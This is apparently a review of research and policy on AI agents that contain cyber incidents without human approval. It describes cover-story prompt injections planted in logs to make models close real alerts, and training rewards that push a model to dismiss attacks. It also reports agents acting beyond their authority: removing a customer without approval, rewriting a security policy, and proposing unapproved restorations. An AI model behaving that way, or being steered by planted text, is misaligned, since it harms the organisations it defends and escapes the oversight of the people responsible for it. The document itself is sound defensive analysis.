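In July, ASD (2026) gave similar advice about using AI agents to improve cybersecurity. It recommended that organisations start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and then expand the agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. They should give the agent only the permissions it needs for approved tasks, monitor its decisions and use of tools, and keep human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

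ASD has also described the pressure to move along that path, warning in May that attackers' use of AI leaves defenders with less warning and less time to respond (ASD, 2026). An August notice shows why ASD remains cautious. In it, ASD (2026) reported that an agent had completed a user's task by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. A SOC that gave an agent a loosely worded goal, such as stopping all suspicious sign-ins, could get an equally unwelcome result.

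### Whether European law requires a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand such a system's limits, override its output and stop it. In general, the article doesn't require a person to approve each action beforehand. A supervisor who can intervene while the system runs may be enough.

Most security tools probably fall outside the high-risk class. A tool would most likely fall inside it as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity or water supply. But recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not themselves rules, and the word "solely" means this one would not cover a product that both detects intruders and shuts down an overheating turbine.

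A security tool could also count as high-risk under the Act because of its use in employment, since the high-risk list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. A tool that scores employees on how likely they are to steal data fits that description much more closely than software that looks for hijacked accounts, which has a different purpose.

The oversight duty doesn't yet apply to any of these systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

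Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An agent that suspends a clerk's account is making an automated decision about a person, so whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the suspension affects them. Losing email for a morning probably isn't significant enough. Locking a bank's customer out of their money for a week might be, as might suspending the account through which a self-employed driver gets work.

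Even then, the law allows such decisions in some cases, including when they are necessary for a contract with the person or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A company that suspends customers' accounts automatically therefore needs someone who can promptly review a complaint, but not necessarily someone to approve each suspension first.

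### Agreeing to containment in advance

Many companies delegate incident response decisions by contract to a managed detection and response (MDR) firm, which monitors their systems and responds on their behalf. The firm needs permission to act on machines it doesn't own, so the two sides usually agree on that permission before an incident. NIST says in SP 800-53 that agreeing on each party's role with outside providers in advance may help.

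NIST's incident response guide suggests that organisations consider authorising third parties to contain certain incidents automatically. Its example is an internet or cloud provider that blocks a large denial-of-service attack. The guide applies the same idea to eradication.

Suppose the clerk's company hires an MDR firm, and the contract offers these invented settings:

- **Ask:** the firm phones the company and waits for permission.
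- **Ask, then act:** the firm phones three contacts and acts if nobody answers within 15 minutes.
- **Act:** the firm contains the attack and then tells the company.

The middle setting suits a company with no night staff, but the contract has to specify whether a voicemail counts as an answer, what happens if the person who picks up has no authority over the payroll server, and who keeps the contact list up to date.

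The contract may not specify whether a person or software at the MDR firm makes the decision. A clause such as "The provider may isolate devices" allows isolation by an analyst after ten minutes of review or by a model after four seconds. A customer that wants a human decision has to ask for one in the contract, because its own policy binds only its own staff and the MDR firm may never have seen it.

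The agreement also needs to cover releasing devices from isolation. If the firm can isolate a laptop at midnight but reconnects devices only during office hours, the customer may have pre-authorised a much longer outage than it intended.

### Who pays for a mistake

The customer bears most of the cost of wrongful containment. Software and service contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at around the fees the customer has paid over a set period, and exclude lost profits. If an MDR customer pays $60,000 a year and its provider wrongly isolates its payroll server, causing a $600,000 loss, a cap of one year's fees would leave the customer with at least $540,000 of that loss.

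Cyber insurance may not cover losses from a wrongful containment. Policies typically cover business interrupted by an attack, but there may have been no attack. The customer would then need cover for accidental system failures, or wording that includes shutdowns meant to limit an attack. Interruption cover also commonly starts only after a waiting period of several hours, so the company might bear the full loss from a morning's outage. A buyer should ask its insurer about these limits before turning on automatic containment.

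These terms affect the cost rule described earlier. When a vendor chooses the confidence threshold at which its software acts, it weighs the harm from delay against the harm from wrongful containment, but the customer bears nearly all of both. The vendor has a reputation to protect, but the threshold that best protects it may not be the best one for a particular customer.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports the six agencies' concern that an agent can obscure the cause of an action, making it difficult to trace accountability and assign liability. The decision records that NIST asks for would help, because without them a customer would struggle to show whether the vendor's model misread the evidence or the customer's own settings were wrong.

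Blame within a company also affects how often people choose containment. *Autonomic Security* (2026), a blog post addressed to security managers, argues that analysts put their careers at more risk by causing a brief outage than by holding back and letting an attacker spread. The outage leads to a review and an angry vice president, while an analyst who held back is recorded in the incident report as having "made a reasonable judgment call under uncertainty". Analysts therefore have a personal reason to wait even when acting would be better for the company. The post proposes that the CISO sign a written policy on what may run automatically, and that the company review failures to act as closely as it reviews actions.

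### A policy that sorts actions by reversibility and asset

A signed policy like this could fit on one page. The invented example below uses two of NIST's criteria: how critical the asset is and how easily the organisation could recover.

| Action | Staff laptops and accounts | Servers and privileged accounts | Industrial controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to undo, little disruption (ending a session, blocking one outside address) | Act alone | Act alone | Ask the plant's engineers |
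| Quick to undo, but stops work (isolating a device, disabling an account) | Act alone, up to 20 an hour | Ask, then act after 10 minutes without an answer | Recommend only |
| Hard to undo (wiping a machine, deleting data) | Ask | Ask two people | Recommend only |

For the phished clerk, the software would end the open sessions, disable the account and isolate the laptop without approval. It would need approval to wipe the laptop, which would destroy evidence as well as malware. The finance director's account might count as privileged because of the payments it can authorise, in which case the software would need approval before acting.

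If the payroll server triggers an alert on the day before payday and nobody answers within ten minutes, the policy lets the software isolate the server. In the earlier worked example, waiting for a person was the better choice that day. The table sets rules for each asset but has no rules for particular dates. A better version would list periods when the software must wait for a person, such as the two days before payday, and require somebody to be on call during them.

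The limit of 20 laptops an hour protects the company if the software makes the same mistake everywhere, but if ransomware reached 200 laptops at once, 180 of them would have to wait for a person. Reaching the limit should trigger an urgent call to someone who can lift it, and the company should test how long that takes.

The policy should also define "quick to undo" carefully, sorting actions by how easily the company can reverse their consequences, which may be much harder than reversing the command. *Autonomic Security* calls disabling a service account, which is used by programs rather than people, "trivially reversible". But if that account runs the payroll job, re-enabling it in the morning doesn't undo a payroll failure at 2 a.m. Once the policy sorts actions this way, software can check a proposed response against the table before running it.

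### The opposite default

The hardest part of such a policy is knowing which assets are critical. Companies often try to build a complete inventory before they automate anything, but *Autonomic Security* argues "that project never finishes". It instead proposes letting the SOC contain any asset that isn't on a protected list.

Under this design, the owners of important applications have until a deadline to register them and explain any special requirements. Unregistered applications get the standard containment policy. According to the post, if payroll fails because the finance department never registered its service account, the finance department is responsible. This gives the people who know which systems are sensitive a reason to tell the security team, which no longer has to work it out on its own.

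The post also recommends a fast way to reverse mistakes. Each automatic action should leave a readable record of what the software detected, what it did and why. If the team can't explain a containment or reverse it within 60 seconds, the action isn't ready for automation. Requests to lift a containment shouldn't go through the ordinary helpdesk queue, where they might take days.

The post also cites the mid-2000s, when companies began replacing systems that only detected intrusions with ones that blocked them, and people worried that the new systems would block legitimate traffic. The post says, without giving data, that users tolerated mistaken blocks better than mistaken alerts, because restoring a connection was easy and investigating an alert wasted an analyst's time. The comparison works well for blocking an outside address but much less well for disabling a service account, where the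 post's own payroll example shows how much harm a mistake can do.

Whether the reversed default is wise depends on how many critical assets the owners forget to register. Suppose wrongly disabling an ordinary account costs $500, wrongly disabling an unregistered critical one costs $600,000, and acting at once on a real attack avoids a $20,000 loss in either case. The software can't distinguish unregistered critical accounts from ordinary ones, so it has to use the average cost across both.

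| Unlisted accounts that are really critical | Average cost of wrongful containment | Probability of attack above which acting pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 200 | About $3,500 | 15% |
| 1 in 20 | About $30,500 | 60% |

If the list is complete, the software can act on slight evidence. If owners have missed one account in 20, it should act only when an attack is more likely than not. A detector with 99% precision would easily meet that threshold, but an agent whose error rate nobody has measured might not. The company can estimate the share of missed accounts by picking 100 unlisted accounts at random and checking what each one does.

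Owners could also defeat the design by registering everything, since nobody gets into trouble for protecting too much. A list that covered most of the company would in effect restore the approval rule. One remedy is to attach an obligation to every entry, for example by requiring the owner to provide someone who can answer at any hour. The company must also keep the list secret.

The two designs are more alike than their defaults suggest, because *Autonomic Security* also sends irreversible or highly disruptive actions to a person, with a recommendation attached. They differ mainly on assets that nobody has classified. Acting by default makes sense for staff laptops and accounts, because few of them are critical and their users will quickly report a mistake. It makes less sense for service accounts, which have no user to notice when they stop working. A company would do better to require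 approval for those until it knows what they run.

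## Experiments on AI agents as incident responders

Companies need to know how often an AI agent will be right if they let it act alone, but vendors rarely publish that figure. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments, most of them on simulated networks or recorded logs. In the most direct comparison, automatic containment took about a third as long as human review but stopped only about half as many attacks from spreading.

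### Faster containment of fewer attacks

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 employees, 343 managed computers and 23 internal services, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. Canale planted many kinds of attack in the company's logs, along with innocent activity that looks similar, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. Both were labelled, so the correct answer for every alert was known.

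The test ran for two days. The detection software spent the first 12 hours learning what was normal, and 73 attacks began after that. Ordinary rules and statistical models detected 39 of them and raised 76 alerts a day. A language model then read each alert, some of the events behind it, and background information about the people and machines involved. It labelled the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", with a confidence between 0 and 1.

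Canale compared having a person review every alert with two automatic policies. Under both, the software closed alerts that the model classified as benign, isolated the affected machine or account when the model's confidence that an alert was malicious reached a threshold, and sent the rest to a person. The two policies used different thresholds.

| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day | Isolations a day | Wrongful isolations a day |
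|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | Not given | Not given |
| Software isolates at 0.8 confidence | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Software isolates at 0.95 confidence | Not given | Not given | Not given | 14 | 1.3 |

Automation contained fewer attacks because the model classified many real ones as benign. Of 76 alerts a day, 16 led to isolation and 6 went to human review, so the model must have closed roughly 54, but only about 33 of the 76 were false alarms.

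Canale also measured this error directly. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it evidence of an attack, which left 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert. The larger Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59, which left 12 attacks with no open alert.

Whether the extra speed was worth the missed attacks depends on how much harm an unnoticed attack does. If harm grows steadily with time and the median times are close to the averages, automation reduces the total harm from attacks only if a missed attack does less harm than an ongoing attack does in about 51 minutes. Ransomware that nobody notices for a weekend would do far more. This estimate leaves out the wrongful isolations and the 70 reviews a day that automation saved, a saving that would matter a great deal to a small team.

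Closing alerts and isolating machines are separate permissions, and the missed attacks came mainly from closing alerts. A company could let the model isolate machines but have a person check every alert it proposes to close. Canale didn't test this combination, but it should keep much of the speed without losing detected attacks. People would still have to review about 60 alerts a day.

The comparison makes human reviewers look better than they are, because Canale modelled them only as a delay typical of working hours. This leaves out the mistakes that real reviewers make and the alerts that wait until morning.

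### How much precision is enough

The cost rule described earlier can turn these results into a decision. Rearranged to compare *C*, the cost of wrongful containment, with *L*, the loss that immediate action avoids, it becomes

*C* / *L* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

The limit on the right-hand side is the number of correct actions for every wrongful one. It is 99 at Microsoft's 99% precision and 7 in Canale's test, where 14 of the 16 daily isolations were correct.

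| Case | Precision | Acting alone pays if *C* is less than |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's standard | 99% | 99 times *L* |
| Canale, 0.95 confidence | 91% | 10 times *L* |
| Canale, 0.8 confidence | 87.5% | 7 times *L* |
| Canale, 0.8 confidence, if attacks were 100 times rarer | 6.5% | 0.07 times *L* |

A limit of 7 would allow software to take many actions without human approval. In the invented payroll example, wrongly isolating the server on the day before payday costs four times as much as the delay. This is below the limit, so software with this precision could isolate the server without asking.

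However, the limit of 7 is based on very few cases. Canale scored a day and a half of activity, or about 24 isolations, three of them wrongful. The true limit could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. The stricter threshold avoided only about one wrongful isolation in the whole test.

A bigger problem is that Canale's simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would, as Canale acknowledges. At a real company, many employees would still do innocent things that look suspicious. If attacks were 100 times rarer and the software still made two wrongful isolations a day, it would make about one correct isolation and 14 wrongful ones each week.

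At that rate, the rule would still let software isolate the clerk's laptop, for which the ratio of *C* to *L* is 0.025. It would no longer let software isolate the payroll server even in a quiet week, when the ratio is 0.2. Employees might not tolerate 14 wrongful isolations a week, however.

An average precision figure also doesn't show who is isolated by mistake. Canale gives the example of an engineer isolated while dealing with an incident, when that engineer's access is most valuable. That mistake would do much more harm than wrongly isolating an ordinary employee.

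Requiring higher confidence from the model may not help much, because its stated confidence is a poor guide to the real probability. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Flash-Lite scored 0.25, the same as a forecaster who always answers 50%, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

Training can also teach a model the wrong trade-off between closing alerts and sending them to a person. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts and then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that an alert is a real attack, closing it earned 1 − 2*p* on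 average and sending it to a person earned 0.5*p*. The model therefore earned more by closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack, a threshold few security teams would want.

Before reinforcement learning, the model closed 36% of the alerts about kinds of attack it had not seen in training. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but has not proved it. In two of the runs, the penalty for closing an alert about an attack was five times as large, which lowers the break-even probability to about 15%, but only one of those runs clearly improved. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples cut the share of these alerts that the model closed to 13%.

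### Putting the approval rule in the prompt

If a company wants software to ask for approval before taking certain actions, the simplest approach is to write that rule into the model's instructions. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 real incidents from a financial firm. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted response plans using five possible actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a machine. Isolating and restoring machines required approval. Each model drafted two plans for every incident, one with the rules in its instructions and one without, for a total of 800 plans.

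The rules raised the share of Claude's plans with at least one unapproved action from 36% to 87%. For GPT-5.2, the share fell slightly, from 54% to 47%. The experiment doesn't explain the difference, but a rule about restoring machines may make a model more likely to suggest restoring one.

A simple program then checked every plan against the rules and removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). Unlike the models, the program gives the same answer every time, and it doesn't depend on how a model interprets its instructions. It removed no step that the firm's analysts had also taken in the same incident.

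The firm's analysts had no violations, but the method made that result almost certain. Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs, so they inferred approval from the type of task an analyst had recorded. The analysts' records also contained no restorations, so any restoration in a model's plan counted as a violation.

The plans still differed from the analysts' work in worrying ways. The models often proposed restoring a machine, and 515 plans left out an administrator password reset that the analysts had carried out. Restoring a machine while an attacker still has an administrator's password risks a second break-in. The checker didn't add the missing resets because no rule required them.

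The models only proposed actions to an analyst, and none ran on the firm's systems. The analyst could have sought approval before acting, but software that carried out the plans as written would have attempted hundreds of restorations without permission.

### Planning a whole recovery

Gao and colleagues trained their response-planning agent on 50,000 examples and compared it with three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on four sets of recorded incidents. Their agent recovered up to 23% faster than the larger models.

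The 23% reduction is in units of time assigned by the scoring, not in minutes. Each action took one unit, or two if GPT-5.2 judged it superfluous, and a plan that never reached full recovery took 20. Isolating a laptop therefore counted as being as quick as rebuilding a server, and a better score meant a shorter plan with fewer wasted steps. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent revise its guesses about the attacker's tactics, so the same model was used in both planning and grading.

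Planning is slow because the agent considers three possible actions at each step and simulates three recoveries for each. On one data-centre graphics processor, the agent took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan. That may be fast enough for deciding how to rebuild a server, but it is too slow for containment. In Darktrace's tests, the fastest AI attacker stole its target file in about ten minutes.

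The agent was also much better at predicting the alerts that follow an attack than those that come from normal activity, which have no clear pattern. Since a wrong prediction makes the agent change its plan, an unexpected false alarm on a busy network could make it respond to an attack that isn't happening.

### Blocking attacks on an emulated network

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) let language models act, but only on a small emulated company network. In each trial, one of two agents defended the network against an attack that imitated the DarkSide ransomware group. The attack scanned the network, spread between machines, contacted the attacker's control server and stole files. One agent looked for traffic to the control server, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network.

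Both agents could search the logs, but the only action they could request was blocking a network destination. Each had to finish with a structured report naming the destination to block. Fixed code blocked it only after checking that the report had the right format and that the requested action was permitted.

The agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials, with one machine infected and no files stolen. The first block came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

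| Model | Attacks contained |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 6 |

In four of the five failures, the model investigated but didn't end with a valid report, so the code took no action. Claude 3.5 Haiku's only failure was one of these four. It wrote eight reports along the way but left the report out of its final answer. Rejecting a malformed report protects the network from a garbled command but leaves the attack running. A live system would need to call a person whenever this happens.

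In one successful trial, legitimate monitoring traffic and the attacker's commands used the same outside address but different ports. A rule based on the address alone would have blocked both or neither. The agent told the two apart by port and program name, and blocked only the attacker's connection.

All 18 trials contained an attack, so they can't show how often the agents would block harmless activity when there is no attack. The trials also repeated one attack scenario, and timing began only after other software had detected something suspicious.

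### Keeping the language model away from the verdict

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The system maps which machines sign in to which others, and a separately trained decision program uses the map to choose what evidence to gather and to reach a verdict. The language model then explains the verdict to an analyst. The rationale is that a large company's sign-in map is too big for a language model to process at once, and a model given only part of it may guess.

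The test used real sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, collected while authorised testers were imitating attackers. On eight days of records that the system hadn't seen in training, it had 91% precision and 87% recall. If containment were equally precise, then under the cost rule the system could act without human approval whenever wrongful containment cost less than ten times the loss avoided. But these figures measure the system's verdicts, and the experiment didn't isolate any machines.

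Canale's detection software did far worse on records from the same laboratory. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, it detected the testers only once, in an alert covering 19 of their 169 attacks. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Canale's software had to pick attacks out of the entire log, whereas SENTINEL-RL starts investigating a machine only after that machine makes 25 sign-ins within ten seconds. An attacker who signed in more slowly wouldn't trigger an investigation.

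Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that ends with human approval. Their breakdown stops when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so it excludes the analyst's decision time. The system spent most of the 6.3 seconds writing the explanation and reached its verdict in a fraction of a second.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the software may do alone. One passage requires a person to approve any change to live systems, but another lets the software quarantine a mailbox after an internal check. The paper classes disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although staff can reconnect a laptop in seconds.

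### Text that attackers plant in logs

Attackers can plant prompt injections in the logs that an agent reads. They can put the text in the names of their own programs, in the commands they run, or, if they are using a stolen account, in the reason they give when requesting emergency access.

The crudest approach is to plant an instruction telling the model to ignore the alert. Canale found that this rarely worked. Across two tests, it made Flash-Lite close one case that it would otherwise have kept open, and it made Gemini 4 close none.

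Cover stories, which make the attacker's activity sound like routine, authorised work, worked much better. Canale had another language model write a cover story, gave it the verdict and had it try again.

| Model | Attacks closed with no planted text | Others closed after one attempt | Others closed after all attempts | The same, with limits on closing alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, up to eight attempts | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% | 30% |
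| Gemini 4, up to four attempts | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% | 8% |

Canale had told the models to treat everything in the logs as untrusted data and never as an instruction. That warning does little against a cover story, because a cover story contains no instruction. It is a false account of what happened, which the model treats as evidence.

A real attacker would rarely see the model's verdict but could guess it if they still had access an hour later. Repeated attempts are also risky for the attacker, because more than 80% of them led the model to classify the activity as malicious. A security team could treat a series of changing explanations as a warning sign.

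### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Canale's main defence is a fixed policy that limits which alerts the model may close. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts, as do alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 from the detection software. The model can close the remaining alerts only if its confidence is at least 0.9.

Across three simulated companies, the detection software found 127 attacks. The policy sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's output, so the model affected the handling of only 25. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, which Canale generated after finalising the design, it missed 4 of 23.

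Canale then used cover stories to try to hide seven of the attacks that depended on the model, but failed to hide any of them. In two cases the model closed the alert that the attacker had targeted, but both attacks had another open alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven cases are too few to show that the defence is reliable. In a repeat run with no planted text, Gemini 4 also closed the only alert for an eighth attack, though it had kept that alert open the first time.

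The policy can't help with attacks that the detection software misses. The full system found 88% of attacks of the kinds Canale had used when tuning its rules, but only 17% of other attacks.

Another defence is to filter the logs before the agent reads them. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a filter that uses a language model to separate logs that describe an attack from logs that contain instructions aimed at the agent. Three of the four authors work for the security company Clone Systems.

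They tested it on 200 hostile texts and 1,000 ordinary log lines. It raised the share of hostile texts caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one ordinary line. The median time per request rose from 0.3 seconds to 14 seconds because each request that passes needs three calls to a model. A faster version took 0.18 seconds but caught only 58% of the hostile texts.

These results are weak evidence about cover stories, because the hostile texts came from public collections of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model do something it should refuse. A calm sentence about planned maintenance contains much less for such a filter to recognise. Blocking also keeps an alert from reaching the agent, so the alert has to go to a person. Otherwise an attacker could hide by getting an alert blocked on purpose.

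Koutidis and colleagues also restrict the agent to a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling an account. The agent chooses an action and a target, and fixed code checks the target's format and builds the command. The agent can still choose the wrong action or target, as it can in the similar designs from Google, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne.

In a trial with three staged attacks, the agent proposed 41 actions, all of which needed human approval and none of which ran. In 36 of them, it correctly chose to block the attacker's address. It once proposed stopping a program but named the wrong target, in a format the code would have rejected. In the attack that used a stolen account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the account. The code would have accepted those blocks, but the attacker could have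 come back from another address with the same password.

None of these experiments measures how often planted text makes an agent contain a legitimate target. For example, an attacker might make a supplier's address appear in the logs as the source of an attack. The address would have a valid format, and blocking an address is a permitted action. *PocketAgents* proposes checking that a target appears in the logs the agent has read, but this would not help if the attacker had planted the address there.

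Other checks could rely on information that the attacker can't change. Software could compare a claimed maintenance job with the company's ticketing system, or stop the agent from blocking anything on a protected list. Both would also guard against the agent's own mistakes.

### What a live network would add

Only *PocketAgents* let a language model's decisions change a working network, and that network had no real users.

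| Experiment | Models tested | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Canale | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 4, Qwen3-4B | Simulated company |
| Barbieri and colleagues, *SOCpilot* | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Records of real incidents |
| Gao and colleagues | A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | Recorded incident logs |
| Barbieri and colleagues, *PocketAgents* | GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini | Emulated network |
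| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | A trained decision program, with an 8-billion-parameter language model for explanations | Real sign-in records |
| Koutidis and colleagues | Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters | Test system with staged attacks |

Several of these models are old. Gemini 4 is the most recent, and Canale ran it at a low reasoning setting. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini suggests that newer models, or more reasoning, might well reduce the errors. But even a much better model would have to distinguish rare real attacks from common innocent activity.

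Real companies also have worse records than Canale's simulated one, where every system keeps logs and every device has a known owner. Many have no complete list of who owns each device, and when Canale removed that list, the detection software raised 64% more false alarms.

Containment actions have few consequences in a simulation. Isolating a simulated server doesn't delay anyone's wages, and a scripted attacker doesn't change tactics after losing access to a machine. These experiments can therefore provide an estimate of how often an agent is right, but they show almost nothing about how much harm its mistakes would cause.

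A company could measure an agent's precision at its real rate of attack by running a trial in which the agent has no permission to act, as Microsoft and Blackpoint do. To also measure the harm done by wrongful containment, the company would have to let the agent act on machines that people are using, and ordinary laptops would be a sensible place to start.

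## Incidents caused by security software and agents acting alone

Past failures give some idea of how a mistaken containment can harm a working company. There seems to be no public case of an AI agent causing an outage while responding to an incident. The well-documented failures involve simpler automation, such as antivirus software and account controls, and the only source for the best-known story about an AI agent is one executive's conference talk.

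| Case | Trigger | Automatic action | Known reach | Time to reverse | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | An update mistook a Windows system file for a virus | Quarantined the file | Under 0.5% of business customers, by McAfee's first estimate | Hours to days | More testing before release |
| Microsoft Entra, April 2025 | False alerts about leaked credentials | Locked accounts | A "small percentage of users" | Unknown | Microsoft corrected its logging |
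| Microsoft Defender, April–May 2026 | An update mistook two security certificates for malware | Removed them from some computers | Unknown | Up to about three days | Microsoft corrected the update |
| Google Cloud and Railway, May 2026 | Unknown | Suspended Railway's account | Railway's 3 million users | 20 minutes for access, 8 hours for service | Railway began removing its dependence on Google |
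| Unnamed Fortune 50 company, reported March 2026 | An AI agent lacked a permission it needed | Rewrote a security policy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was far larger than most of the incidents in the table, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. It is excluded because CrowdStrike's software crashed while reading a faulty update, not because it took an automated containment action.

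### A system file mistaken for a virus

On 21 April 2010, McAfee sent its customers a routine virus definition update, number 5958, that made its antivirus software mistake svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run many of its services, for a virus. According to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), the false alarm occurred on Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Microsoft warned that computers would restart repeatedly once the software had quarantined the file.

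404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), an affected customer's notes from a meeting with a McAfee engineer, explains how the fault got through testing. Another McAfee engineer had changed the test environment to match a government defence customer's systems, and nobody changed it back. This hid the problem on Windows XP.

McAfee had already copied the file to many servers, so the company could not withdraw it quickly. Large customers used a central tool, ePolicyOrchestrator, to send new definitions to all their computers. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reported that the tool seemed to have spread the faulty file faster. The tool could not send out the repair because the affected computers had lost their network connections.

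McAfee estimated that the fault had hit less than 0.5% of its business accounts, a statement it later revised, according to CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*. Each account is a whole organisation, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many computers were affected; the customer who met the engineer had thousands of broken machines. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reports that the problem apparently affected only people who used a scanning setting that was off by default.

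Afterwards, McAfee promised automated checks on changes to its test environment, three rounds of testing for each update and a list of critical system files that its software should never quarantine. It offered to reimburse home users for reasonable repair costs and gave business customers the option of a free year of an automated "health check" for their McAfee software, which was unlikely to cover the cost of days of repairs.

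Sixteen years later, Microsoft made a similar mistake that was easier to reverse. A Defender update on 30 April 2026 classified two of DigiCert's root certificates as a Trojan. Computers use root certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine. Some administrators reported that Defender had removed the certificates (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). A government notice, *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*, warned that this could disrupt secure connections and checks on signed software.

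Microsoft released a corrected update, and DigiCert's statement, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), said that installing it should restore the certificates automatically. By 3 May, users were reporting that the fix worked (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Unlike McAfee's customers in 2010, these users could still receive the repair over a working network.

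Microsoft's 99% precision standard did not protect against this error, because it covers attack disruption and not ordinary antivirus detection.

### A precaution that locked people out

The lockouts in Entra ID, Microsoft's service for checking sign-ins, began when Microsoft mistakenly stored some users' refresh tokens. It normally records only information about the tokens, and it found the mistake on 18 April 2025, according to the advisory quoted in Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025). Microsoft invalidated the tokens, which was a sensible precaution because anyone who obtained one might have been able to use it. According to SOCRadar, a security company, Microsoft explained that this set off false alerts that the users' credentials had leaked, and that the alerts led to lockouts.

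*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) is a locked-out user's first-hand report. The audit log listed a component called MACE Credential Revocation, which the user had never come across. Microsoft's systems had added it to the organisation's directory at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April. At 05:01, within about a minute of being added, it cancelled the user's existing sessions.

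SOCRadar reports that Microsoft dated the false alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, but the event in the user's log occurred a day earlier. Microsoft also gave customers differing explanations, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Some administrators blamed the new component and others the token problem. A confusing explanation can prolong the outage, because an administrator who can't tell a false alert from a real leak has good reason to keep the account locked.

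### Access back in minutes, service back in hours

The Railway case has the best public timeline. Railway runs other companies' applications, partly on its own hardware and partly on servers rented from Google and Amazon. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report*, Railway's own description of the outage, that Google Cloud's automation wrongly suspended Railway's account on 19 May 2026 as part of an action against many accounts. They don't say why the automation acted, and the suspension may have had nothing to do with security, so the case is useful mainly for what happened next.

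| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Staff find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:29 | Google restores access, but the servers stay off |
| 22:35 | Applications hosted outside Google start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All of Railway's disks are ready again |
| 01:38 | Railway can handle network traffic again |
| 06:14 | Railway has restored service and moves to monitoring |

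Google reversed its decision 19 minutes after the first failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Disks, servers and networking each had to be recovered separately. Applications on Railway's own hardware and on Amazon's servers kept running, but Railway's network relied on a system hosted by Google to find them. The network had a temporary copy of the routes, and when that expired, customers could no longer reach those applications.

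During the recovery, Railway's systems sent GitHub, a site for storing code, so many repeated requests that GitHub began limiting them, which blocked some users from signing in. Railway has since started removing the dependence on Google that let the outage spread. Google had suspended only one account, but InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) gives the number of Railway users as 3 million.

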